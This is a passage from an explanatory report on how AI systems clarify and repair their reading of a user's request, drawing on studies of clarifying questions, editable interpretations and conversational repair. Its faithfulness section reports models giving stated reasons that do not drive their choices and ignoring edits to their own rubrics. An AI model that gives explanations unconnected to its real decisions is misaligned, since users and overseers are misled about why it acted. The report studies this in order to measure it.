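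A generic clarifying question leaves the person to work out what information is missing. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) give an example in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, using a financial table that covers 2018 and 2019. A user asked for the operating loss carryforward (past losses that a company can set against future taxes) without naming a year. One model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user replied that the question was about the operating loss carryforward, and the model gave the wrong figure. Another model asked which period the user meant, was told the end of 2019, and gave the right figure.

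Generic questions can still be useful when the system has overlooked something. "Is there anything you'd hate to see on this poster?" doesn't name an attribute, but the client might answer "lots of text". The system would not have learned that from a precise question about the lettering. When a mistake would be serious, a system might do well to ask one generic question alongside its precise ones.

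Some questions cost more than they seem to because the person can't answer them. If a designer asks the client what contrast ratio she wants, she may guess to be polite. A guess between two options is right half the time, and a system that trusts it can expect

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65

which is worse than the 0.72 it would have got without asking. A better question would be how far away the children will stand, since she knows that and the system can work out the lettering from it. Someone who hasn't yet formed a preference needs another kind of help, such as questions that lead her to one.

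### Training a model to ask

Earlier researchers mostly used prompts or training on good conversations to get models to ask clarifying questions. Pranav and colleagues describe CLAM, a 2022 method that has a model classify whether a request is ambiguous and, if it is, prompts the model to ask. STaR-GATE, from 2024, has a model practice with a simulated user, then trains it on the conversations that led to good results. Li and colleagues object that this doesn't credit each question separately, so if a conversation contains one useful question and two pointless ones, the model learns to ask all three.

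Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) address the incentive that Su and Cardie blame. They simulate what would happen after each clarifying question and prefer the question whose answer best helps the model recover what the user meant. A rater who sees only a question next to a finished answer can't judge how much the user's reply would help.

Li and colleagues' own method, CIGAsk, separately rewards the decision to ask and the usefulness of the clarifying question. During training, the model reads a question and any table or passage that comes with it, and can then think, ask for clarification or answer. If it asks, GPT-4o plays the user, using instructions that include the full intended question. The model makes five attempts at each question and can ask for clarification up to three times per attempt. A standard training algorithm then makes the model more likely to repeat the attempts that received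 higher rewards than the others.

Each attempt earns a reward for the final answer, based on how many words it shares with the correct one. Each clarifying question also earns a reward for the information it brought in. To measure this, a frozen copy of a model, which doesn't change during training, estimates how probable the correct answer *y*\* is with and without the user's reply:

gain = ln P(*y*\* | conversation with the reply) − ln P(*y*\* | conversation without the reply)

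Suppose the frozen model gives the correct figure a probability of 0.2 before the user's reply and 0.8 after it. The gain is ln 4, or about 1.39, which the method multiplies by 0.3 for a reward of about 0.42. If the user just repeats the request, the probability hardly changes and the reward is close to zero. A misleading reply can make the reward negative.

The reward for deciding whether to ask depends on whether the dataset labels the question ambiguous.

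| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

A model can therefore earn this reward only by asking about ambiguous questions. It earns nothing for not asking about clear ones, which are the majority in two of the three datasets.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Their main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. The scores below are for the larger model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

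| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to ask first every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Training on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without the information reward | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
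| CIGAsk without the reward for deciding to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |

When prompted to decide whether to ask, the model asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. The example conversations improved its answers, but it didn't ask at all until the reward-based training. Without the reward for deciding to ask, it asked much less, and more of its questions failed. Sometimes it asked a question and answered it itself before the user could reply.

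Only part of the gain over example conversations comes from asking. A version trained only on the quality of its answers achieved nearly half of the total improvement, reaching 0.683, while asking for clarification on 8.7% of the ambiguous questions.

The full model still asks for clarification too often. Out of 1,000 questions in PACIFIC, about 160 are ambiguous. The model would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of those and on 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three in five of its requests would be unnecessary. The same training worked much better on another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked about 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. Gemma's answer score of 0.774 was also higher than the 0.726 reported for SGP, a 2025 training method with an adjustable penalty for asking, but the two tests followed different procedures.

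The Qwen model asked clarifying questions on 5.6% of TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of NQ Open questions, both unlike the questions in its training. Li and colleagues count this as restraint, but the model may be failing to notice that many of these questions are underspecified. Huang and colleagues' classifier labelled 15.9% of TriviaQA questions underspecified, and Su and Cardie cite an estimate of more than half for Natural Questions, the source of NQ Open.

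These results rest on one training run per setting. When Li and colleagues changed the reward for deciding to ask from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5, the answer score fell to about 0.70, lower than when they removed either of the two new rewards. Some of the differences between versions may therefore be due to chance. The method's advantage over plain prompting is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

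The simulated user is a bigger concern for using the method with people. GPT-4o was told to answer only what the model asked and to push back on vague questions. A real user who hears "Could you provide more context?" might well reply "Sorry, I meant 2019", so the training probably makes generic questions look less useful than they are. The training also assumes that the user always knows the answer. When a smaller model played the user, its replies fitted the intended question in only one of eight cases that Li and colleagues checked by hand, and the model trained with it asked for clarification on only 46.2% of ambiguous questions. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which an unreliable answer made a question less useful.

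CIGAsk would be hard to apply directly to the client's poster, because it needs a known correct answer and a label for every ambiguous request. It also applies the same penalty to every unnecessary question, however serious a mistake would be. Pranav and colleagues avoid the need for one correct answer by hiding some details from a detailed description of an image and rewarding the assistant for recovering them. In a study with 76 people, the trained assistant helped users get closer to a target image with fewer questions.

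### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in a document called the Model Spec. In a February 2025 version, OpenAI told models to state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI made this a guideline, its weakest kind of rule, which a model can set aside if the context suggests that the user would want something else.

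OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) connects clarification with the risk of damage. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and ask as appropriate. This is close to an informal version of the value of information. If the best action is the same under every likely reading of the request, the user's answer can't improve it, so there is no reason to ask. OpenAI left the model to judge how sensitive an action must be to warrant a question, and acknowledged that its released models didn't yet fully follow the document.

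OpenAI published a later version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company's notice, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. It argues that models have to understand people's intentions because instructions can't cover every situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that under the new rules a model should check with users if it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection, or if it finds an opportunity they might want. It should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. The new text also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

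Mowshowitz reports that when a question is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities if it can. For the poster, it could draw one version with cartoons and another with a few bold shapes. The client could then just pick one, which may be easier than answering a question about a design she hasn't seen. An agent asked to "handle" a payment request can't do this, because it can't both pay the request and reject it.

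## Showing the person how the system has read the request

Offering the client two posters is one way to show her how the system has read her request. The system could also list what it plans to include before drawing anything: bright colours, rounded lettering, cartoon animals and all the original text. She could then replace the last item with "one line of text" and get a poster closer to the one she pictured.

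Showing the client a list of the system's choices has an advantage over asking questions, because the system doesn't have to identify which choices are doubtful. A system that is wrongly sure about cartoons won't ask about them, but its list would still include them. The client also has to act only if something on the list is wrong.

If she sees only the finished poster, she must infer what the system understood differently, decide what to correct, and then express the correction indirectly through another prompt or edit, as Subramonyam and colleagues point out. *ECHO* (2026) reports interviews with ten people who make slides with AI tools. They struggled to work out why a tool had chosen a particular layout, and seven used the word "anxious" or "stressed" about the trial and error.

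Correcting the system's reading of a request can also have a more lasting effect than correcting one poster. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), which classifies existing systems, describes a loop in which the system proposes an interpretation, the user corrects it, and the system applies the correction to later outputs. If the client crosses out cartoons in the system's reading of a poster request, the matching leaflet should also have none. Systems can already infer what users want from their behaviour, but they rarely keep the result in a form users can inspect and revise.

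### What the system can show

| What the system shows | Example for the poster | What the client can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes and values | Rounded lettering, cartoon animals | A wrong value, or a missing attribute such as the amount of text |
| Assumptions | A parent will read the poster aloud | A mistake about the situation that explains several wrong choices |
| Priorities | Fun counts more than legibility | A trade-off she would make the other way |
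| Examples | A birthday invitation in the planned style | A wrong overall style that she might find hard to describe |
| Rival interpretations | A poster full of cartoons beside one with a few bold shapes | An option she prefers |

Correcting one assumption can fix several things at once. If the client changes "a parent will read it aloud" to "children will see it from across a hallway", the system has reason to change the lettering, the contrast and the amount of text.

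A missing attribute is harder to spot than a wrong value because nothing on the list draws attention to it. Showing the client two contrasting posters can help, provided the client sees how they differ. In the experiment on image variety described earlier, experts did far better at comparing sets of images when the instructions named the attribute to look at. A system that offers two posters should therefore label them with the difference, such as "lots of text" and "little text".

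### Turning the reading into a prompt

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, a Google DeepMind agent that shows how it has interpreted an image request as an editable "belief graph". The graph lists the things that may appear in the picture, their attributes and the relations between them. It includes things the user didn't mention and gives each one a probability and an importance score. For a request for a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might show a 9% chance that the cuisine is American and a 35% chance that there is a fork.

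When the user edits the graph or answers a question, a language model writes a new prompt that combines everything so far. The agent rebuilds the graph from this prompt and sends the prompt to an image generator. The graph therefore describes the prompts the agent might write. Hahn and colleagues make clear that it does not describe what the image generator would do with the user's original words.

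The main tests focused more on the value of asking questions than on the value of editing. A simulated user answered each agent's questions about a target image for 15 turns. On 30 scenes chosen to represent design work, the best agent scored 0.955 out of 1 for how well its images matched the target descriptions, compared with 0.353 for images made without questions. But this agent did not use the belief graph to choose its questions. The two agents that used the graph scored 0.855 and 0.685.

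Hahn and colleagues also surveyed 143 regular users of image generators, and 88% thought a graph of the things in a picture could help or was likely to help them. They were rating a proposed feature, so the figure measures expected rather than actual help.

In *Intent Tagging*, Gmeiner, Marquardt and colleagues (2025) describe IntentTagger, a slide-making system that shows its reading of a request as small labels, or tags. It turns a longer prompt into tags and suggests more, such as "Audience: Beginners". The user can rewrite a tag, pick an alternative from a drop-down list or delete it, and the system generates the outline and slides from the tags that remain.

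Twelve people used both IntentTagger and an existing chat-based tool to make a six-slide presentation for teenagers. On a six-point scale, they rated their control over the process 2.67 points higher with IntentTagger, but they rated how well the slides matched their expectations only 0.92 points higher. The chat tool was a weak baseline because it kept producing 20 slides and often did not reduce the number when asked.

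*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) combines an editable list of requirements with contrasting pictures. Someone who types "an app icon for hiking" sees pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails, and picks one. The choice then appears in the list, where the user can change it or add other requirements before the system turns the list into a prompt.

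In the study, 128 people each made an image of their own choosing, half with this system and half by writing and rewriting prompts. They rated how well their tool had helped them express and achieve what they had in mind. The total was 21.84 out of 28 with the new system and 18.23 with ordinary prompting, a difference of 19.8%. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups. This is good evidence for the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the panel contributed. Adding or changing requirements made up 13% of users' actions, while choosing among the pictures made up 54%.

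### Turning the reading into controls

Some misreadings are hard to correct in words. *Brickify* (Shi, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a designer making a Halloween poster, who can easily ask for pumpkins "in front of" a building but will find it much harder to describe exactly how large and how close they should be. The tool extracts subjects, styles and colours from reference pictures and turns each into a token on the screen. The designer resizes, groups and links the tokens, and the tool converts the arrangement into instructions for the image model.

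Twelve experienced designers tried to reproduce given designs with Brickify and with text prompts. With Brickify, they expressed what they wanted more precisely and with less mental effort, and they refined their designs faster. Brickify's tokens show which parts of a picture the system has picked out, although the designer supplies most of the interpretation.

In Atelier, a photo editor described in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026), the system proposes the interpretation. When a user types "make the leaves pop", a language model chooses suitable operations from the editor's standard set and gives them starting values. The user then sees two controls, "Leaf contrast" and "Crisp detail". In the paper's example, raising "Leaf contrast" from 100 to 128 increases the underlying contrast setting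 from 20 to 49 and also adjusts the whites and blacks. The user can open the control and change each setting separately.

Twelve people with image-editing experience edited one photo with these proposals and another without them. Eleven preferred having the proposals. Participants took about the same time either way but made more than twice as many adjustments per minute with the proposals. They treated the proposals as a starting point, accepting only 35% of them unchanged on average.

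Yet they reported less control when the system made proposals. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), and a study of twelve people with many measures can easily produce such a result by chance. Still, in a direct comparison, six people felt more in control without the proposals and three felt more in control with them. The interviews suggest that people felt less in control because they could change a control without knowing why the system had proposed it or chosen its value.

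### Whether the stated reading drives the result

A system could show the client a sensible list and base the poster on something else. A language model produces the list the same way it produces any other text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model has no access to information about how it reached its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to come from introspection. If the list did not influence the poster, the client would waste time correcting it and might wrongly believe she had fixed the problem.

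Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer more encouraging evidence. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted how each would answer about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The measure was

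gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that an explanation removes, so an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% has a gain of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so most of the errors remained. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which means they contained information about the model itself.

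In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested stated reasons more directly. Small open models chose among candidates with short profiles and said what a rejected candidate's profile lacked, such as a date of death. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying it and asked again. When three of the models chose among four candidates, this changed their choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The difference was not statistically significant for three other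 models, or for the original three when they chose among six candidates. In about 32% of cases where a model gave a specific reason, the profile already contained what the model said was missing.

These results are hard to interpret because tiny changes can affect a model's answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* gives the example of removing a comma. Rastogi therefore needed the irrelevant sentence for comparison, and one changed answer doesn't prove that a stated reason mattered.

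Plunkett and colleagues found that training can make models report more accurately how much weight they give to different attributes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cautions that such training may teach a model facts about its own preferences, which it then recalls without monitoring the decision it is making. A client could use an accurate report either way, but a recalled fact about how the model usually designs posters might be wrong about the one it is designing for her.

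### Testing a reading by editing it

If later posters follow the list, the client can use it without knowing whether it describes the model's inner workings. She can test whether they do by changing "all the original text" to "one line of text". Since posters vary from one attempt to the next, a developer should compare several from before and after the edit. If one poster in ten had little text before and eight in ten have little text after, the edit raised the rate by 70 percentage points. The bright colours, which she didn't change, should stay.

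*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests on twelve open models, using tasks with a definite right answer. In one task, a model graded a chemistry answer by marking each item in a rubric true or false and then giving a score. The researchers changed some of the marks and asked for the score again. They knew what the new score should be because a fixed rule linked the marks to the score.

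The study measured how often a model's decision matched its own rubric or checklist, and then how often it matched both before and after the edit. On three of the four tasks, the second rate was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average. In fact-checking, for example, it was 49%, compared with 72% for the first.

The models followed edits less reliably when they could reach an answer without the list. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, traced a short program step by step and then predicted its output. Its prediction matched its trace 74% of the time, but matched both before and after an edit only 16% of the time, probably because it could work out the output directly from the program. In chemistry grading, where the score depends on the rubric, the strongest models lost only about 6 to 13 points. A poster system might also bypass the list, since it still has the original request, which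 makes cartoons likely.

Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced a mistake than one that corrected a mistake. This is worrying for the client, whose edits would all be corrections. Current systems may follow edits more often, because the models tested are well behind today's best and were run with any reasoning mode switched off.

Stronger instructions helped only a little. Training models to follow edited lists helped substantially, and the problem largely disappeared when a separate tool calculated the result from the list. Atelier's sliders similarly act directly on the photo, so the language model can't ignore them. Poster software could enforce a word limit or a minimum letter size in the same way, but nobody has a comparable rule for making a poster that sparks a child's curiosity.

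A system can read a request correctly and still fail at a later step. One person using Atelier wanted a green boat. She felt that the system had understood what she wanted and which object she meant, but the boat didn't turn green. Editing the list wouldn't have helped her, because the list was already right.

### The cost of reading and the pull of suggestions

Showing a list takes the client's time, just as asking does. In the earlier example with four wishes, questions about the amount of text and the bold shapes were worth 0.20 and 0.12. After a penalty of 0.05 for each question, asking both was worth 0.22. A list would cover all four wishes, which were worth 0.38 in total, but only if she noticed every mistake. If she notices a share *q* of the mistakes and reading the list costs 0.10, its value is

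0.38 · *q* − 0.10

This is 0.24 if she notices 90% of the mistakes and 0.13 if she notices 60%. The list is better than the two questions only if she notices more than about 84% of them.

A full belief graph would be much longer than four lines, and she might skim it. The system could shorten it by leaving out everything it is sure about. But if it were wrongly sure about cartoons, it would leave out that belief, and the list would lose its main advantage over asking.

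Suggestions can also influence what people ask for. When Gmeiner and colleagues had people make a presentation about a hobby, an average of 73.5% of the tags in use at the end came from the system's suggestions. Some of these were probably ideas people were glad to have. But one person using Atelier said he got hooked on the suggestions and "used my brain a little less". Another said even a brief look at the AI's version was enough to prime a user. If the client accepts a list without thinking, her approval is weak evidence that it matches what she wanted.

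### Overestimating the system and storing what it infers

A tidy list can make a system seem to understand more than it does. The requirements panel built by Wen and colleagues shows only what the system has recorded, and the image generator may still fail to follow it. A minority of users reported occasional inconsistencies in details such as colours. Users may also overlook a biased assumption if it seems normal to them. Labelling the list "Plan for this poster" rather than "What you want" would imply less understanding, and the client might check it more carefully.

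Corrections last only if the system stores them, which creates a record of the person's goals and preferences. *IntentLint* (2026) describes a tool that uses data analysts' shared notebooks to infer what they are trying to do. The tool writes its conclusions as editable rules and checks new prompts for conflicts with them. In a study with 16 analysts, it made people more aware of their collaborators' intentions. Showing inferred intentions to collaborators could also expose something an analyst would rather keep private, or spread a wrong guess about that analyst to the whole team.

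The client's list could be sensitive too. It might record that one of the children struggles to read, which would help with the next poster, but she may not want a software company to keep that information. Old preferences can also be wrong for a new task. The cartoons she removed from a hallway poster might suit a leaflet. A cautious design would apply each correction only to the current task unless she chose to save it, and would let her see and delete what she had saved. Sessions lasted about 25 minutes in the study by Wen and colleagues and 60 to 90 minutes with Atelier, too short to learn how people feel about a profile that grows over months.

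## Repairing a misunderstanding after the first result

If the client never saw a list of the system's choices, or only skimmed it, she discovers the misunderstanding when the crowded poster appears. She can see that something is wrong but may not know what, so she and the system have to find the fault before they can correct it. People do this constantly in conversation, and researchers have studied the process since the 1970s.

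### Who signals the trouble and who fixes it

The classic account of repair is *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977), which analysed recordings of everyday talk. It prefers the word "repair" to "correction" because people also interrupt themselves when they have made no mistake, for instance to search for a name. Either the speaker or the listener can signal the trouble, and either can fix it. A speaker who says "this year, I mean this quarter" does both. If a listener asks "Who?" and the speaker answers "Sibbie's sister", the listener has signalled the trouble and the speaker has fixed it. Listeners sometimes correct a speaker outright, but speakers fix their own words far more often.

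Speakers usually catch a problem before they finish their turn. If they don't, the listener can signal it in the next turn. But a listener who has misunderstood may reply without noticing, and then the speaker has to correct the misunderstanding after the reply. In one recording, a woman asks which ones are closed and which are open. The other person starts pointing them out, and she explains that she means the roads, not the shelters.

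The client is in the same position as that woman. The system drew the poster without asking her anything first, so the poster is her first evidence of how it understood her request. Conversation analysts call a correction at this point third-position repair, because it comes after the original words and the reply to them.

The earlier figure of one repair about every 1.4 minutes comes from *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015). In 48.5 hours of recorded conversation between relatives and friends, they found 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled trouble. The recordings covered 12 languages from five continents, including Argentine Sign Language. Three kinds of signal accounted for 92% of cases on average. "Huh?" doesn't identify the trouble, "Who?" identifies the part that needs fixing, and "She had a boy?" offers a guess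 that the speaker only has to confirm.

Listeners generally chose the most specific signal they could, even though "Huh?" takes the least effort. Dingemanse and colleagues estimated that listeners used an open signal such as "Huh?" 39% of the time in ordinary conditions and 78% of the time in noise. If the first attempt failed, listeners usually became more specific. A specific signal is longer, but it saves the speaker from repeating everything. The signal and the fix together were about as long as the turn they repaired.

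By this standard, "too childish" is close to "Huh?", because the system has to guess which part of the poster is at fault. "I wanted one line of text" would take the client more thought but save the system a lot of guessing. However, a listener who asks "Who?" knows which word she missed, while the client may dislike the whole poster without being able to say why. In that case, "too childish" is the most specific thing the client can say.

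### How partners settle on shared terms

People also repair the names they give to things. In a task that Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe, one person had to get a partner to arrange 12 abstract shapes, called tangram figures, in a particular order. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) used this kind of task to argue that the two people produce a description together. One offers a phrase, and the pair repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. Ideally the first phrase is simple and the partner accepts it by letting the conversation move on.

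When partners refer to the same things repeatedly, they come to use the same words and need fewer of them. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark proposed in 1996 that this happens because the partners have made a "conceptual pact". *When conceptual pacts are broken* defines such a pact as a temporary, flexible agreement to view an object in a particular way. These pacts vary from pair to pair. In one of Brennan and Clark's experiments, people in two separate conversations had a 10% chance of choosing the same term for the same common object.

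If the client and the system agree that "museum style" means few words and large shapes, she can use that term to describe the leaflet she wants. However, partners may repeat a term just because they used it before, without agreeing on how to see the thing it refers to. If a language model repeats "museum style" back to her, that is little evidence that its next design will match her idea.

In *Shades of confusion*, Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) studied how well people coordinate when they start with different associations. First, 485 people picked the colour they most associated with each of 40 words, from a choice of 88 colours, and then repeated the task. Nearly everyone chose similar colours for "lemon", but the choices for "fairness" varied widely. People also tended to change their own answers on the words they disagreed about.

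People could also tell which words were contentious. Their estimates of how many others would share their choice correlated at 0.88 with actual agreement. This is consistent with the earlier finding that people overestimate how many others share their view of a finch or a whale. The correlation shows only that people expected more agreement on "lemon" than on "fairness", and it would be just as high if everyone overestimated agreement by the same amount. So the client might know that "appealing" is a riskier word than "yellow" and still expect too much agreement on both.

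In a second experiment, 107 pairs played a guessing game. One player saw a target word and sent a colour, and the partner had to pick the word from four options. Both then saw whether the guess was right, and they swapped roles after each round.

| Words in the game | Correct in the first round | Correct in the sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| People mostly agree on the colour | 67% | 91% |
| People often disagree on the colour | 54% | 78% |

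Both kinds of word improved by 24 percentage points. After the game, partners' colour associations had moved closer together for the words they had practised, but hardly at all for other words. The player who sent the first colours changed less, and the other player ended up nearer to their partner's original associations than to their own.

If the same thing happens with posters, the system has an advantage because it draws first. The client may drift towards its cartoons after a few drafts, and the two would then agree on something other than what she originally wanted. The game was also easier to learn from than a design task, because each round had a right answer that both players saw. In the design task, the system learns what the client wanted only if she tells it.

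### The cycle of an alignment game

Subramonyam and colleagues propose a structure for this kind of exchange when the misunderstanding comes from a difference in concepts. They call it an alignment game, after the "dialogue games" linguists use to describe recurring patterns of talk.

The game begins with evidence that the two sides differ. The client might say outright that they mean different things by "playful", but more often the evidence is indirect, such as a poster that surprises her. One side then makes an alignment move, a step meant to reveal, change or test part of a frame. The move can be a question or an instruction, but the client could also point at a poster she likes or shrink the text box herself.

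The other side responds by accepting the move, rejecting it, making a counterproposal, interpreting it differently or carrying out part of it. This response is new evidence of how the other side understood the move. One or both sides then revise their frames and check whether the problem is resolved. If it isn't, they repeat the process. The game ends when the remaining differences no longer matter for the task, or when someone gives up or postpones the issue.

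The client's idea of what she wants can also change. After seeing a draft, she may decide that three lines of text are better than one, or both sides may arrive at a design that neither had in mind.

In most current tools, the user does nearly all the work of repairing a misunderstanding. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that the system could sometimes start the repair instead. For example, it might say that it has been interpreting "professional" as visually restrained, point out that the user's examples suggest authority and clarity, and ask which matters more. The researchers acknowledge that this is demanding, since the system would have to track both its own interpretation and the evidence about the user's.

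### The three families of moves

The framework lists 34 moves and sorts them by what they act on. Ten act on the situation, meaning the facts, materials and goals that each side interprets. Ten act on the process of interpretation, for example by suggesting an analogy. The other 14 change the frame directly. The table gives some of the most useful moves, with examples adapted to the poster.

| Acts on | Move | Example |
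|---|---|---|
| Situation | SpecifyContext | The poster will hang at the end of a hallway |
| Situation | Filter | Leave the camp's logo alone and look at the title |
| Situation | Example | Here are three museum posters I like |
| Situation | CounterExample | It shouldn't look like this party invitation |
| Process | Elaborate | What do you mean by "playful"? |
| Process | Decompose | Let's treat letter size, weight and spacing separately |
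| Process | AnalogicalMap | Lay it out like a metro map |
| Process | Counterfactual | What if we could only print in black and white? |
| Frame | ScopeAttribute | The amount of text matters too |
| Frame | ProbeValue | Which is better, this lettering or the lighter one? |
| Frame | SetConstraint | The planets must look like planets |
| Frame | SetWeight | Legibility counts more than fun |
| Frame | Reframe | Treat this as a campaign poster, not a flyer |

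An attempt to repair a misunderstanding can fail if the other side lacks the background it relies on. An analogy to a metro map is useless to someone who has never seen one. Asking for heavier lettering works only if both sides already treat lettering as important. Examples can also mislead. A client might attach a museum poster of dinosaurs for its empty space, and the system might copy the dinosaurs instead.

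The boundaries between the families are blurry. The framework's table lists Simulate, which asks the other side to imagine a scene, as a move on the situation, but its text gives "Imagine a five-year-old seeing this from across the hallway" as an example of a move on the process. For a human designer, learning where the poster will hang differs from picturing a child there. A language model receives both as more text in its context, and the client has no separate way to influence how it retrieves or reasons. So the families may be more useful to her as a reminder of what she could say than as a description of what happens in the system.

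Subramonyam and colleagues present the 34 moves as a vocabulary that others can extend. They don't claim that the list is complete or that anyone has shown which moves work best.

### Choosing a move

The choice depends first on how precisely the client has identified the problem. If she knows only that something feels off, a direct instruction may miss the problem, and she would do better to look for evidence, such as by comparing two versions. Once she knows the problem is length, she can just say how much text she wants.

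She should also consider how much the difference matters. The client may dislike the poster's thin border, but if nobody will notice it from the hallway, she can leave it alone.

Effort also matters, and so does the damage a correction does to parts that were already right, which Subramonyam and colleagues call collateral change. A broad correction such as "think of a museum" is more likely to cause it. They point out that people sometimes realise the whole framing is wrong but keep making small corrections because they are afraid of losing what works.

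Some invented numbers show how these considerations trade off. With the earlier weights of 0.4 for little text, 0.3 for bold shapes, 0.2 for bright colour and 0.1 for no cartoons, the crowded poster has a mismatch of 0.8, since only its colours are right. Suppose the client can give three precise instructions, one for each fault. Each works 90% of the time and changes nothing else, so the expected mismatch afterwards is

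0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

Alternatively, she can ask for a museum poster. This corrects each fault 80% of the time but has a 30% chance of muting the colours, which leaves

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.22

The precise instructions give a better poster, but she has to work out and write three of them. If each instruction takes effort worth 0.05, the totals are 0.23 for the precise instructions and 0.27 for the museum request, so the precise instructions are better because their total is lower. If each takes 0.10, the totals are 0.38 and 0.32, and she should ask for the museum poster. If she can't say what the three faults are, she can't write the precise instructions.

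If the software lets the client preview a change, undo it or keep the old version alongside the new one, a broad move does little harm when it goes wrong. She can also limit the harm by adding "keep the colours". Subramonyam and colleagues don't expect anyone to make these calculations during a conversation, and they offer no formula for choosing a move.

### Repairing the poster, turn by turn

The client says the crowded poster is too childish. The framework calls this a Flag, which marks something as wrong. It is evidence that the client and the system understand the request differently, but it doesn't show where they differ. Guessing at this point could make the poster worse, as in the earlier example.

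Instead it asks what she means by "childish", which is an Elaborate move. She says there is too much on the poster for a child to take in. Her answer is a ScopeAttribute move because it adds the amount of text to the system's frame as something that matters. The poster hasn't changed yet, so the mismatch is still 0.8.

The system has now determined that she wants less text, but not how much less. It makes a ProbeValue move, showing her one version with a single line of text and another with three. She picks the single line, which reduces the mismatch to 0.4.

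The system then uses the free space for a larger cartoon astronaut, so it has applied her correction about text, but its concept of what children like hasn't changed. She realises that if she asked it to remove the astronaut, it would probably draw something similar, so she tells it to think of a children's museum and not a birthday party. This AnalogicalMap move changes several things at once. A few bold shapes replace the cartoons, but the colours become muted, because many of the museum posters the system draws on are restrained. The mismatch is now 0.2, all of it due to collateral change.

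The client asks for the bright colours of the first draft (a ProposeValue move), and the mismatch drops to zero. She still has to check the result, and from across the room she can't read the title, because the system has set it in bright yellow on white. The poster satisfies all four of her wishes but fails a condition that neither side had mentioned. She asks for a contrast of at least 4.5:1 (a SetConstraint move), and the system darkens the letters. She can now read the title from the far wall, so she stops revising.

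The exchange took five corrections, and most of the work went into finding out what to ask for. If she had known that at the start, she could have written one message asking for a single line of dark text and bold shapes in the same bright colours, with no cartoons.

### The quiz generator's reading of "important"

Subramonyam and colleagues also apply their moves to problems that earlier studies reported in three AI tools, for writing quizzes, programming visual art and writing essays. They interpret the poor questions from the quiz tool described earlier as a difference over what makes part of a textbook passage "important", and sketch how a teacher could repair it.

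First, in a move called Present, the tool shows which qualities it is using to judge importance, such as how often a name appears, where a sentence stands in the passage and how unusual its words are. The teacher uses Prune to remove name frequency and unusual words. She then uses Simulate to ask what a student would need to understand to apply energy transfer to a new problem. This brings in qualities the tool had left out, such as causal relations and depth of explanation. Finally, she uses SetWeight to make causal relations count for more, and the tool writes a new question. In the illustration, the original question is about the form in which solar energy reaches Earth, and the new one is about how its transfer helps drive the climate.

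The repair here depends largely on Present, the step in which a system displays its reading, because the teacher can't remove a quality she doesn't know the tool is using. Present is also the first step in the art tool's repair, yet it appears in none of the framework's three tables of moves. The omission may be an oversight, but it leaves the tables without a name for this step.

The example is an untested analysis, since no teacher carried out this repair. Even if a different reading of "important" caused the poor questions, the teacher might have got the better question by including her learning goal in the original request. A useful experiment would compare the whole repair sequence with adding that one sentence to the request.

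### Whether people bother to correct a model

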